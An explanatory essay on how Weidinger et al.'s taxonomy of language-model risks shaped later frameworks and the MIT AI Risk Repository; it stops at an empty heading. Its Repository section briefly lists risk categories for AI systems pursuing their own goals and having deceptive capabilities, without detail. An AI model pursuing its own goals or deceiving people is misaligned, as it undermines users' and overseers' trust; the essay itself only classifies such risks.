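# How Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy of language-model risks influenced later AI risk taxonomies and policy documents

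## The original taxonomy and its revisions, 2021 to 2023

A risk taxonomy is a grouped list of the ways a technology could cause harm. One of the first broad taxonomies for language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, came from the AI company DeepMind in December 2021. In it, Laura Weidinger and 22 co-authors sorted 21 ethical and social risks into six areas. Other researchers, and later government bodies, drew up their own lists, which include many of the same risks. This overlap alone does not show that one list drew on another, because people who study the same technology tend to notice the same problems. To judge whether the original influenced a later list, readers need to know what it contained, what it left out and how its authors changed it.

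### Who wrote it, and how

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues wrote *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) to help organisations that build language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to guide research on reducing the risks. All 23 authors listed DeepMind as their affiliation, and three also listed a university. DeepMind released the report together with a paper on Gopher, its own language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The taxonomy is therefore a developer's account of the risks in systems it was itself building. In its announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, DeepMind called an overview of the risks an essential step towards mitigating harm.

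*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest description of the method. This is the conference version, presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The team began with horizon-scanning workshops, where DeepMind researchers from several disciplines discussed harms that had already appeared and harms that might. They then reviewed literature to deepen the analysis and catch gaps, drawing on philosophy, gender studies, political science, technical safety research, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. Finally, they grouped the risks by theme.

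The taxonomy was based on expert judgement from inside one company. Weidinger et al. said in 2021 that they hoped to work with outside partners and communities later. Neither version gives a rule for deciding whether two related harms count as one risk or two, which matters for the counting problem below.

### Six areas and 21 risks

Weidinger et al. marked every risk as observed or anticipated. In 2021, "observed" meant a well-documented problem that needed mitigation, and "anticipated" meant that researchers still had to establish how likely the harm was and under what circumstances. The 2021 list has 11 observed and 10 anticipated risks. The 2022 definitions are clearer. An observed risk is one already evidenced in language models, while an anticipated risk has yet to appear but seems likely enough to deserve attention.

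| Risk area (2021) | Observed risks | Anticipated risks |
|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| II. Information Hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
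| III. Misinformation Harms | Spreading false or misleading information; causing material harm through poor information, e.g. in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal actions | None |
| IV. Malicious Uses | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyber attacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| V. Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Promoting stereotypes by implying a gender or ethnic identity | Overreliance or unsafe use after users treat a system as human-like; exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulation |
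| VI. Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms | Environmental harms from operating models; unequal access to benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a risk from spreading *true* information. Misinformation Harms covers false output that nobody intended to be harmful, and deliberate disinformation goes under Malicious Uses.

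The six areas are based on different criteria. Malicious Uses covers harms that users intend, Human-Computer Interaction Harms covers harms from one type of product, the conversational agent, and the last area covers broad economic and environmental effects. As a result, some harms appear in two areas. Gender stereotypes, for example, belong to area I when a model's text repeats them and to area V when a designer gives an obedient assistant a woman's name.

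### One risk from cause to mitigation

One risk in the taxonomy is that models leak private information. Developers train large models on text scraped from the web, some of which contains phone numbers, addresses and other personal details, often posted by someone else. A model can memorise passages word for word during training and later reproduce them. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that at least 0.1% of the samples drawn from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, consisted of text copied verbatim from the training data. Some of that text identified real people, and the model produced it without being tricked into doing so. Memorisation increases as models get larger.

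The harm resembles doxing, the malicious publication of someone's private details. The report's main example is Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company ScatterLab. The chatbot disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. A class action followed, and the company was fined for harvesting user data without consent.

Developers can remove private data before training, train with differential privacy, or restrict who uses the finished model and for what. Differential privacy is a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from what a system releases. Weidinger and colleagues recommended pursuing such measures in parallel, but warned that cleaning the data and training with differential privacy may both be impractical for text scraped from the web. In their conference paper of June 2022, they still reported differentially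 private fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) only for small models.

The neighbouring risk in the table, correct inference, shows why Weidinger et al. split up the privacy risks. A model might infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from patterns in other people's data, even with no record of that person in its training set. The victim suffers much the same violation, but removing that person's details from the training data would not prevent it.

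### What the authors left out

Weidinger and colleagues limited the 2021 report to risks from *operating* language models. They deliberately set aside:

- harms from training, including the working conditions of data annotators (the people who label examples for a model to learn from), hardware supply chains and, apart from brief references, the environmental cost of training
- risks that depend on a specific application
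- multimodal systems, which combine language with other domains such as vision or robotics
- capabilities that they expected to be several years away
- superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human

Weidinger et al. also did not weigh benefits, so the taxonomy cannot be used to judge whether a given model is worth having. It was out of date from the start, since the team began work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. They called the result "merely a starting point".

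The boundaries between areas were not entirely strict even at the time. Conversational agents are an application but have their own area, an exception that the 2022 paper makes explicit. That paper also cites training emissions in its section on operating models, because most of the available evidence concerned training. Training Gopher produced 380 net tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, comparable to about 300 passenger round trips between London and New York.

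Much of what later frameworks added falls under these exclusions. Once image generators were in wide use and annotators' working conditions had made the news, anyone compiling a list of AI harms had reason to include harms from both, whether or not they had read Weidinger et al. A new category in a later framework is therefore poor evidence for or against influence, because it may be a deliberate extension of the 2021 list or may only reflect when the framework was written.

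### The 2022 conference paper

In 2022, the area "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" became "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and the sixth area became "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". These changes help trace the taxonomy's influence, because a later author who borrows the wording shows which version they used.

The list itself changed more than the abstract suggests. Weidinger and colleagues again announce 21 risks, but the body of the paper contains 20, ten observed and ten anticipated. (The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks extracted from existing frameworks, also lists 20 for this paper.) The difference comes from three changes:

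- Information Hazards went from three risks to two. The authors folded the separate entry on sensitive information, such as trade or military secrets, into the entries on leaking and inferring.
- Misinformation Harms also went from three to two. Leading users to unethical or illegal actions lost its own heading and survives as a few sentences under material harm.
- Human-Computer Interaction Harms went from three to four, because nudging, deception and manipulation became a separate risk from the extraction of private information.

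The list lost two entries and gained one, which leaves 20 risks. The paper doesn't explain why it still gives the total as 21, but the figure was probably carried over from the report. The paper still discusses every risk from the report.

Two risks also changed labels. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to benefits went from observed to anticipated. The first change seems to reflect a new judgement about what counts as observation more than new facts, because the 2021 report had already cited two of the paper's main pieces of evidence. One was a student's use of GPT-3 to write convincing fake news, and the other was a study in which human raters could not tell machine-written fake news from the real thing. Since the labels depend partly on judgement, a later work that disagrees with one of them has not necessarily found an error.

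### The 2023 revision

By October 2023 the question had shifted from which risks exist to how to test for them. That month, 13 Google DeepMind researchers, six of them from the original team, published *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). They were surveying existing safety tests and needed a list of harms to sort them by, so they synthesised one from earlier taxonomies. They described the list as a basis for the survey and disclaimed any novelty for it. They cite the 2021 report alongside eight other taxonomies, including 2023 frameworks by Shelby and colleagues and by Solaiman and colleagues, so ideas could by then flow back to DeepMind as well as out from it.

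The number of areas stayed at six. The table lines up the three versions, with the number of risks in each area in brackets.

| 2021 report | 2022 paper | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity (4) | Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion (4) | Representation & Toxicity Harms (3) |
| Information Hazards (3) | Information Hazards (2) | Information & Safety Harms (2) |
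| Misinformation Harms (3) | Misinformation Harms (2) | Misinformation Harms (3) |
| Malicious Uses (4) | Malicious Uses (4) | Malicious Use (4) |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms (3) | Human-Computer Interaction Harms (4) | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms (4) |
| Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms (4) | Environmental and Socioeconomic harms (4) | Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms (5) |
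| Total: 21 | Total: 20 | Total: 21 |

The revised taxonomy again lists 21 risks, but not the same ones. It adds defamation and the use of a person's likeness without consent, as in deepfakes, and no longer lists surveillance or censorship. The fifth area changed the most. It used to cover the hazards of talking to a human-like machine, and it now covers damage to people's agency and integrity by any means, including the use of an artist's work as training data without permission. The observed and anticipated labels now apply to individual examples, marking each as real or hypothetical, instead of to the risks themselves.

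The revision covered several topics that had previously been excluded. It listed exploitative data sourcing as a separate risk, with annotators' exposure to toxic material as the example. It counted environmental damage from developing models as well as from using them. It also covered images, audio and video. The authors thought these media needed no new top-level area, but they noted that harmless parts can be harmful in combination. For example, the caption "these smell bad" is innocent beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people.

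Weidinger and colleagues' main innovation was to propose three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more context than the one before. Capability evaluation examines the system and its components, for instance by measuring how often a model produces false statements. Human interaction evaluation studies people using the system, and could test whether users believe those statements. Systemic impact evaluation covers institutions, the economy and the environment, and could measure whether public trust in shared information declines. In principle, a tester can examine any risk in the six areas at any layer.

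Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported that 85.6% of the evaluations their team found addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters of these evaluations tested only text output, and the team found none for video.

It seems fair to call the 2023 taxonomy a revision of the 2021 one, although it also drew on other people's work. Its synthesis of nine sources suggests a new taxonomy by some of the same people, but its risk areas continue those of 2021. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the team, kept the 2023 names for its six areas and described them as similar to those of 2021, while extending the survey to more than 200 evaluations.

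### Three grades of evidence for influence

A citation is the weakest evidence that a later work owes something to the Weidinger taxonomy. It shows that the later authors knew of the taxonomy, but they may have read only the abstract. When a citation is grouped with eight others, it is little evidence of what the later work took from any of them.

Use of the taxonomy's content is stronger evidence of influence. A later document may quote a definition, adopt a particular risk or base a specific claim on what Weidinger and colleagues wrote. The borrowed passage can then be identified, although the document's overall design may come from another source.

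The strongest grade of influence is adoption of structure, where later authors base their own scheme on the six areas or a recognisable part of the arrangement. The best proof is a statement that they did so. Without one, similar headings are only suggestive, because DeepMind named earlier papers by Bender, Bommasani, Patterson and their colleagues as work on which it built, and a later list that includes bias and environmental harm could have drawn on those papers directly. Unusual choices are better evidence than obvious ones. Many people would put discrimination on a list of AI harms, but far fewer would independently file privacy leaks under "information hazards".

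## Two academic frameworks of 2023: Shelby et al. and Solaiman et al.

In 2023 two research groups published broad frameworks for the social harms of AI, and both cited the Weidinger taxonomy. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al.) quoted the taxonomy and drew on it for several specific harms, but took its main headings largely from earlier research on fairness. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat et al.), a guide for testing AI systems, cited the taxonomy as background. The evidence of influence is therefore moderate for Shelby et al. and weak for Solaiman et al.

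### Five types of harm from 172 sources

Shelby and colleagues wanted to give people who build technical systems a shared vocabulary for sociotechnical harm, which arises from a system together with the social conditions in which people use it. They covered much more than language models, including search engines, recommendation feeds, face classifiers and voice assistants. Eight of the 11 authors worked at Google, part of the same corporate group as DeepMind.

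Shelby et al. began in February 2022 with a scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a broad topic. They searched a large computing database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm" and found 85 articles. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the output of NGOs and professional bodies. After excluding 38, they had 172.

Two researchers separately went through the sources and gave each new kind of harm a code. The team merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical injury" and "physical harm", and grouped the rest. They named a group after the dominant term in the literature where there was one. After several rounds, they had five types of harm, divided into 20 sub-types.

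| Type of harm | What it covers | Initial codes | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Outputs that reflect or reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups | 14 | 6 |
| Allocative | Decisions that distribute resources or opportunities unfairly | 11 | 2 |
| Quality-of-service | Systems that work less well for some groups | 10 | 3 |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to a person's sense of control | 66 | 4 |
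| Societal | Large-scale damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | 68 | 5 |

Three of these headings are older than the Weidinger taxonomy. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harms in 2017. "Quality-of-service harm" comes from a 2020 Microsoft report on Fairlearn, a toolkit for assessing fairness. Shelby and colleagues kept these names because researchers already agreed on them. They also took their six kinds of representational harm from Katzman and colleagues' study of image tagging.

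The agreement Shelby et al. found came partly from their search, which included the phrases "allocative harm" and "representational harm". Even so, the three fairness headings cover only 35 of the 169 initial codes. The other 134 went into interpersonal and societal harms, two headings that developed during the analysis. None of the five headings appears to come from Weidinger et al.

### What they took from Weidinger et al.

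The body of the paper cites the 2022 conference version of the Weidinger taxonomy in eight places:

- in the background section, as an example of a taxonomy for one kind of model
- under stereotyping, with a quotation about language that treats "doctor" as if the word excluded women
- under economic loss, with a quotation about models that exploit artists' ideas without strictly breaching copyright
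- under health and well-being, for distress as an emotional harm
- under privacy, for false inferences about a person, for example about their sexuality, on which others then act
- under information harms, for the spread of dominant ways of thinking through language models
- under large-scale economic harms, for damage to creative economies
- under environmental harms, as one of seven sources

This is use of content, the middle grade of evidence. Both quotations have page numbers. The privacy citation also suggests a close reading, because the title of the matching risk in the Weidinger taxonomy mentions only *correct* inferences. Someone who had read only the list of risks would have had no reason to cite it for false ones.

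Shelby and colleagues did not, however, keep the original arrangement. They used the quotation about doctors as their example of stereotyping, although Weidinger et al. used it to illustrate "exclusionary norms", which they listed separately from stereotypes. Shelby and colleagues also cited the paper for a claim about text-to-image models and creative economies, which goes beyond its taxonomy of language-model risks. They used the conference paper as a source of examples, and it was one of their 244 references.

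### Sorting by model or by harm to people

Shelby and colleagues also explained why they did not organise their list around a model. They thought a taxonomy like Weidinger et al.'s works well for someone studying a single model, because it directs attention to that model's technical problems, but less well for people who build products. For example, a social media service may use one model to rank posts, another to filter abuse and a third to caption images. Harm may come from how these models work together or how people use the service, and a list of language-model risks does not cover either.

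The argument is convincing for a search engine or a social network, but less so for a simple chatbot, where one language model performs most of the functions. It is also more a criticism of scope than a correction, because Weidinger et al. had said from the start that they were excluding application-specific risks.

"Undermining creative economies" shows what the choice involves. The three frameworks place it differently:

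- The Weidinger taxonomy has it as a single risk, in the area that also covers automation, unequal access and the environment.
- Shelby and colleagues mention it twice. An artist's lost income is economic loss, a kind of allocative harm. Damage to creative work as a whole belongs to large-scale economic harms, which are societal.
- Solaiman and colleagues divide it between intellectual property and the labour market, both under "labor and creativity".

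Suppose an AI system imitates an illustrator's style and the illustrator's clients stop commissioning work. A developer using the Weidinger taxonomy has one risk to consider and would naturally begin with the model's output. An assessor using the five types of harm would investigate both whether the illustrator lost income and whether the trade was harmed. Evidence for the first would be in the illustrator's accounts, and evidence for the second in employment and pay across many illustrators. The answers can differ, since one illustrator may lose work while the trade grows.

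Categories that are precise about victims can group together systems that have little in common technically. Economic loss also covers algorithms that cut off creators' advertising income and algorithms that charge people different prices for the same product, so the heading does little to help an engineer work out what to fix. The illustrator is an awkward fit too, because Shelby and colleagues define allocative harms as withholding information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups, and an illustrator need not belong to one.

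Sorting by harm works better for unequal performance. Weidinger et al. list "lower performance for some languages and social groups" as one risk, while Shelby et al. divide its consequences into alienation, extra effort and lost benefits. Shelby et al. cite a study of speech recognition that found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Some people also change how they speak to be understood, and others feel the product was not meant for them, but a single error rate does not measure either effect.

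This scheme drops the Weidinger taxonomy's separate heading for malicious use because it does not sort harms by intent. Stalking and harassment come under technology-facilitated violence, election interference comes under political harms, and accidental misinformation shares a sub-type with deliberate disinformation. Intent may matter little to the person harmed, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding whom to give access to a model, so the Weidinger taxonomy is more useful for that decision.

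### A guide to evaluation

Solaiman and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to move towards an official standard for evaluating the social impacts of generative AI. They observed that there was none for which impacts to evaluate or how to evaluate them. Their guide covers text, images, audio and video. It separates what evaluators can examine in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application, from what they can examine only in society.

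For the base system there are seven categories:

- bias, including stereotypes and other representational harms
- how the system handles cultural values and sensitive material
- disparate performance, meaning worse results for some groups than for others
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- the financial costs of building and running the system
- energy use and carbon emissions
- the labour of data workers and content moderators

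For people and society there are five, with 12 subcategories:

- trustworthiness and autonomy
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority
- labour and creativity
- ecosystem and environment

Most entries suggest what to evaluate. The base-system entries also discuss the limits of the available methods, while the social ones propose ways to reduce the harm. For example, to evaluate disparate performance, evaluators can judge a model's output in less common languages or accents by the criteria they use for the language or accent it handles best. According to the guide, the lack of data that makes a model worse in a language also tends to leave evaluators with fewer tests for it.

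The authors declared existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or its future, "out of scope". Weidinger et al. had also left out superintelligence, but so many studies cover only current systems that this similarity doesn't count as borrowing.

Solaiman and colleagues cite the 2021 report in their review of related work as an example of a risk taxonomy. Their entries on privacy, overreliance, misinformation, surveillance and jobs, where borrowing would be most likely, rely on other sources. So does the passage on how the guide relates to harm taxonomies. In that passage, Solaiman and colleagues say that such lists strongly overlap with what evaluators should examine, but that most of them lack evaluations. They also don't adopt distinctive terms such as "information hazards". A later, expanded version adds DeepMind's 2023 revision to its references. It also lists the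 paper by Bender and colleagues that DeepMind had built on, so some of the resemblance could come from a common source.

The guide may in turn have influenced DeepMind's 2023 revision, in which Weidinger and colleagues also separated tests of a system from tests of its effects on society. But their middle layer, which covers how individuals interact with a system, has no direct equivalent in the guide.

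### What the guide adds, and what it covers thinly

Three of the guide's categories go well beyond the 2021 list.

*Financial costs* concern who can afford to build AI. Weidinger et al. had considered unequal access to a model's benefits, but mainly for users who lack the hardware, software or skills. Solaiman and colleagues suggest estimating the cost of data, computing and labour. They cite, among other sources, a 2022 company post advertising GPT-3 quality for under $500,000, and caution that computing costs alone leave out much of the expense.

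*Data and content moderation labour* covers a topic that the 2021 report deliberately left out. Companies pay crowdworkers to collect and label data, rate a model's answers and remove harmful material. According to Solaiman and colleagues, some employers seek out people with few protections, including refugees and prisoners, and some underpay them or refuse to pay at all. Much of the work involves long exposure to violent or abusive material. The guide recommends checking working conditions against existing standards, such as a list of 18 criteria for fairer online piecework, and documenting who did the work and under what instructions. It acknowledges that a lack of disclosure makes this hard to evaluate from outside.

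In 2021, Weidinger et al. classed surveillance as a malicious use and placed exclusionary norms under discrimination. Solaiman et al. put surveillance, military use and the imposition of one culture's values on another in a single category, *concentration of authority*, because all three can give some groups power over others. For example, a model that works best in English may push people elsewhere to use English. Solaiman et al. wrote in 2023 that governments had not yet used generative AI to accumulate power at a national level, but that military interest was growing.

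The guide has much less on misuse and misinformation, which made up seven of the 21 risks in the 2021 report. Misinformation comes under trust in media, where the suggested evaluation is mostly to survey how much people trust AI systems, institutions and the news. The guide also notes that researchers do not agree on what counts as misinformation. Cyberattacks, voice-cloning fraud and phishing share one short paragraph within the entry on military use and surveillance. That entry suggests counting where such systems are in use, for example by the number of devices sold, which would not show whether a model makes an attacker more capable.

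The guide's structure may partly explain why it omits misuse. Misuse depends on both what a model can do and what a user intends, so it doesn't fit neatly into a division between base system and society. But the omission makes the guide a poor substitute for the Weidinger taxonomy, especially for anyone concerned with security.

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2025) published the work as a chapter, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, in an Oxford University Press handbook.

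### The Risk Cards objection

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, doubted that a company could use any general taxonomy to determine whether a particular use of a model was safe. Their argument depends on defining a hazard as a possible source of harm, a harm as the bad outcome, and a risk as the combination of that outcome's likelihood and severity. For example, a swimming pool is a hazard, drowning is a harm, and the risk of drowning depends on who uses the pool.

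In these terms, a model's tendency to state falsehoods is a hazard. The risk may be high when someone asks about politics and low when someone wants help with a short story. A general taxonomy that lists the tendency has the same entry for both uses. Derczynski and colleagues therefore called taxonomies "invaluable" for mapping harms but "too broad" for assessing individual risks, naming the Weidinger taxonomy and that of Shelby and colleagues as examples.

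Their alternative was a set of cards, each a short document about one risk. Each card contains evidence that the harm is real, a description of who could suffer it and under what conditions, and sample prompts with the harmful output they produced. Assessors choose the cards that matter for their planned use, and anyone can add or edit a card.

Each card also has to include its risk's place in existing taxonomies, so Derczynski and colleagues reprinted all 21 risks from the 2021 report under their six areas, next to the categories of Shelby and colleagues. They gave every entry a code, such as W6.3 for "Undermining creative economies". They adopted the Weidinger structure more clearly than either of the two larger frameworks did, although they rejected the taxonomy as a method of assessment.

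The objection seems right, and Shelby and colleagues would probably accept much of it. They say that people anticipate harms best when they have a specific use in mind, and they offer their taxonomy as a supplement to an organisation's existing assessments. The disagreement with Solaiman and colleagues is greater. The later version of their guide recommends giving every category equal importance because each test provides only limited information, whereas Derczynski and colleagues hold that every deployment has its own priorities. One weakness of the cards is that they have no field for likelihood, although Derczynski and colleagues include it in their definition of risk, so an assessor still has to estimate it separately.

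In DeepMind's 2023 revision, Weidinger and colleagues answered part of the objection by accepting that harm depends on the setting and proposing ways to study it there. They pointed out that people may trust a system more when their friends and colleagues all use it, an effect that a test of the model alone would miss. They also noted that some data centres draw cooling water from nearby sources, so measuring the actual environmental impact may require a detailed local study.

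But the revision does little to help an assessor choose which risks to examine for a particular product, which is what the cards were designed for. A hospital and a games studio using the same model would start from the same six areas, and each would have to work out for itself which mattered most.

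## The MIT AI Risk Repository and later citations, 2024 to 2026

The clearest case of influence is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. Its creators state that they built one of its two classifications from the 2022 version of the Weidinger taxonomy. They also published each revised list of categories, so readers can see what they kept from the taxonomy rather than infer it from similar headings.

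*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten researchers, seven of them at MIT, responded to inconsistent terminology for AI risks. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. In 2024 they searched academic databases, followed citations and consulted experts, and found 43 documents that each proposed a broad classification of AI risks. They copied out the 777 categories and subcategories in these documents, and then needed a scheme to sort them.

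### Starting from an existing framework

The team used best-fit framework synthesis, a review method from health research that is quicker than building categories from scratch. Reviewers choose a published framework and try to assign every item to one of its categories. They then look for themes among the items that don't fit, and add, rename or rearrange categories to include them. They repeat this until every relevant item has a category.

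Slattery and colleagues chose the 2022 paper because it and the related papers of 2021 and 2023 were among the most cited in their review. They also considered its categories among the most comprehensive, although it covered only language models, and noted that Weidinger and colleagues had revised them over several publications. In their supplementary notes, Slattery and colleagues add that several of the categories, such as privacy, misinformation, bias and malicious use, seemed to be common in other taxonomies. These are sensible reasons for choosing a starting point, but they don't show that the six areas divide AI risks better than another scheme.

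The result was the Domain Taxonomy, which classifies risks by type of hazard or harm. The team built a separate Causal Taxonomy by the same method, starting from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy asked when an AI system became dangerous and whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

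If someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the Domain Taxonomy classifies the risk as disinformation, and the Causal Taxonomy classifies it as human, intentional and post-deployment. Only the domain label comes from Weidinger et al., so a later project that borrows the causal labels alone is not evidence of Weidinger et al.'s influence.

### Three rounds of revision

One author coded 100 of the 777 risks, discussed the results with a colleague and revised the categories. The same author then coded another 100, and finally the remaining 577.

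The first round changed the taxonomy the most. Many of the risks that did not fit the six existing categories concerned technical failures or weaknesses in AI systems, so the team added a seventh category for them. They also added subcategories for security vulnerabilities, competition between developers, governance failure and the delegation of essential decisions to AI. They supplemented the 2022 definitions with matching ones from the 2021 report and the 2023 revision. After this round, the Domain Taxonomy had 24 subcategories.

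In the second round, the team reworded categories to apply beyond language models and reduced the total to 22. Lethal autonomous weapons no longer had their own entry, and the final taxonomy covers them mainly under weapon use, on the grounds that a human usually makes the decision to deploy them. According to the notes, this round also added AI welfare, the possibility that people might wrong a sentient AI system. But the first round's list already includes "AI sentience and rights", so the addition probably came earlier.

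After the third round, the team split one entry in two, for a total of 23. One covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the other covers AI systems that merely have dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development. The team later added multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, bringing the total to 24 in the 2026 version.

Slattery and colleagues do not trace each risk from round to round, so the table matches the 2022 risks to the 2026 subdomains by name and description.

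| Risks in the 2022 paper | Subdomain in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Merged |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Broadened |
| Lower performance for some languages and social groups | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Renamed |
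| Leaking sensitive information; correctly inferring it | 2.1 Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information | Merged |
| False or misleading information; material harm from poor information | 3.1 False or misleading information | Merged |
| Disinformation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Merged |
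| Code for cyber security threats | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Broadened |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Kept |
| Overreliance and unsafe use; exploiting trust to obtain private information; nudging, deception or manipulation | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Merged |
| Unequal access to benefits | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Broadened |
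| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Renamed |
| Undermining creative economies | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Broadened |
| Environmental harms from operating models | 6.6 Environmental harm | Broadened |
| None | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks; 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality; 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure | Added |
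| None | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 Opaque decisions; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Added, as a new domain |

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses all six risk areas from Weidinger et al. (2022) as domains, in their original order. This adoption of the paper's structure is the strongest grade of evidence for its influence. Of the 24 subdomains, 13 derive from the 2022 list and 11 are new. When the team coded the 2022 paper against the finished taxonomy, they placed its risks in the same 13 subdomains.

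The Repository lacks two distinctive features of Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy. It replaces the term "information hazards" with "Privacy & security", so a search of later frameworks for the old term would miss it. The absence of an unusual term is therefore poor evidence against influence. The Repository also drops the distinction between observed and anticipated risks, as neither of its classifications records whether a harm has already happened.

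### Exclusionary norms and gendered assistants

Weidinger et al. used "exclusionary norms" for language that treats one group as the default, as in their example about doctors. This entry had become "Misrepresentation and exclusion" after the first round, and after the second it had joined stereotypes and discrimination in subdomain 1.1, whose name no longer mentions exclusion. The Repository's long description of 1.1 mentions that stereotypes can exclude people, but it attributes the harm to inaccurate beliefs about social groups. It barely covers text that leaves a group out without stating any belief about it.

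The 2022 paper also had a separate entry, under human-computer interaction, for assistants whose name or design implies a gender or ethnicity. That entry was gone after the first round. PromptRiskDB's page *Promoting harmful stereotypes by implying gender or ethnic identity*, which appears to copy the Repository's record of this risk, also lists it under 1.1.

The move ended the double listing of gender stereotypes. But it also put a biased sentence and a company's decision to give its assistant a woman's name under the same label, though they call for different remedies. The causal labels don't restore the distinction. PromptRiskDB lists the timing of the gendered-assistant risk as post-deployment, presumably because that is when users meet the assistant, but the company would normally choose the name before release.

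### The starting framework as a lens

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework creates a "lens", which may make their synthesis differ from the perspectives of the documents they reviewed. To limit this, they coded each risk by its authors' exact wording instead of guessing what the authors meant. This protects the meaning of individual entries but doesn't remove the effect of the categories the coders started with.

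The seventh domain is an example of that effect. It covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, that fail under unusual conditions, that nobody can explain, or that may deserve moral consideration. These topics have little in common except that the Weidinger taxonomy had no place for them. More than three quarters of the documents in the Repository discuss at least one of them. A team that had started from a framework about catastrophic risks would probably have split this domain into several, and might have combined discrimination and misinformation into one.

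The treatment of intent is a less obvious example of the starting framework's influence. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a harm is intentional, so the Domain Taxonomy did not strictly need a domain for malicious use. The team kept one anyway, and coders marked between 82% and 89% of the risks in each of its three subdomains as intentional. The Domain Taxonomy also splits false content between two domains, depending on whether someone meant to deceive, whereas Shelby and colleagues put both kinds in one sub-type. The starting framework may not be the only reason for these choices, since many other frameworks also list misuse separately.

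The sorting was also somewhat circular, because the 43 original documents included the Weidinger papers of 2021, 2022 and 2023. Some of the risks the team sorted came from the same taxonomy as the categories, so they were bound to fit well.

The database has since grown to 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The 31 added documents all came from recommendations by experts and the public. The team placed 1,506 entries (87%) in the Domain Taxonomy, and the rest lacked detail or did not meet the definition of a risk. There are fewer distinct risks than entries, because the same risk may appear in many frameworks and the database counts both broad categories and their subcategories.

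The 948 additional entries led to only one new subdomain, for multi-agent risks. This could mean that the taxonomy was nearly complete by 2024, or that its categories are broad enough to absorb almost any risk, as they absorbed exclusionary norms.

Testing whether different people assign the same risk to the same category would help settle the matter. Slattery and colleagues have not done this with coders from outside the team, and they list this among the study's limitations. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the other reviewers when necessary.

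Two other groups have produced partial evidence. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the Repository's risks into the seven domains. Its answers matched the team's labels 83% of the time. They argued that many of the mismatches were not really errors, because the domains overlap. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts label 2,285 AI incidents from the news by domain, cause and level of risk. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

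Both results are encouraging, but neither tests whether people working independently would assign the same domains. A language model's agreement with the team's labels is only weak evidence that people would agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues' experts were revising labels that a language model had already suggested, which probably made them agree more often, and the single agreement figure covers other labels besides the domains.

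### Citation counts and habits

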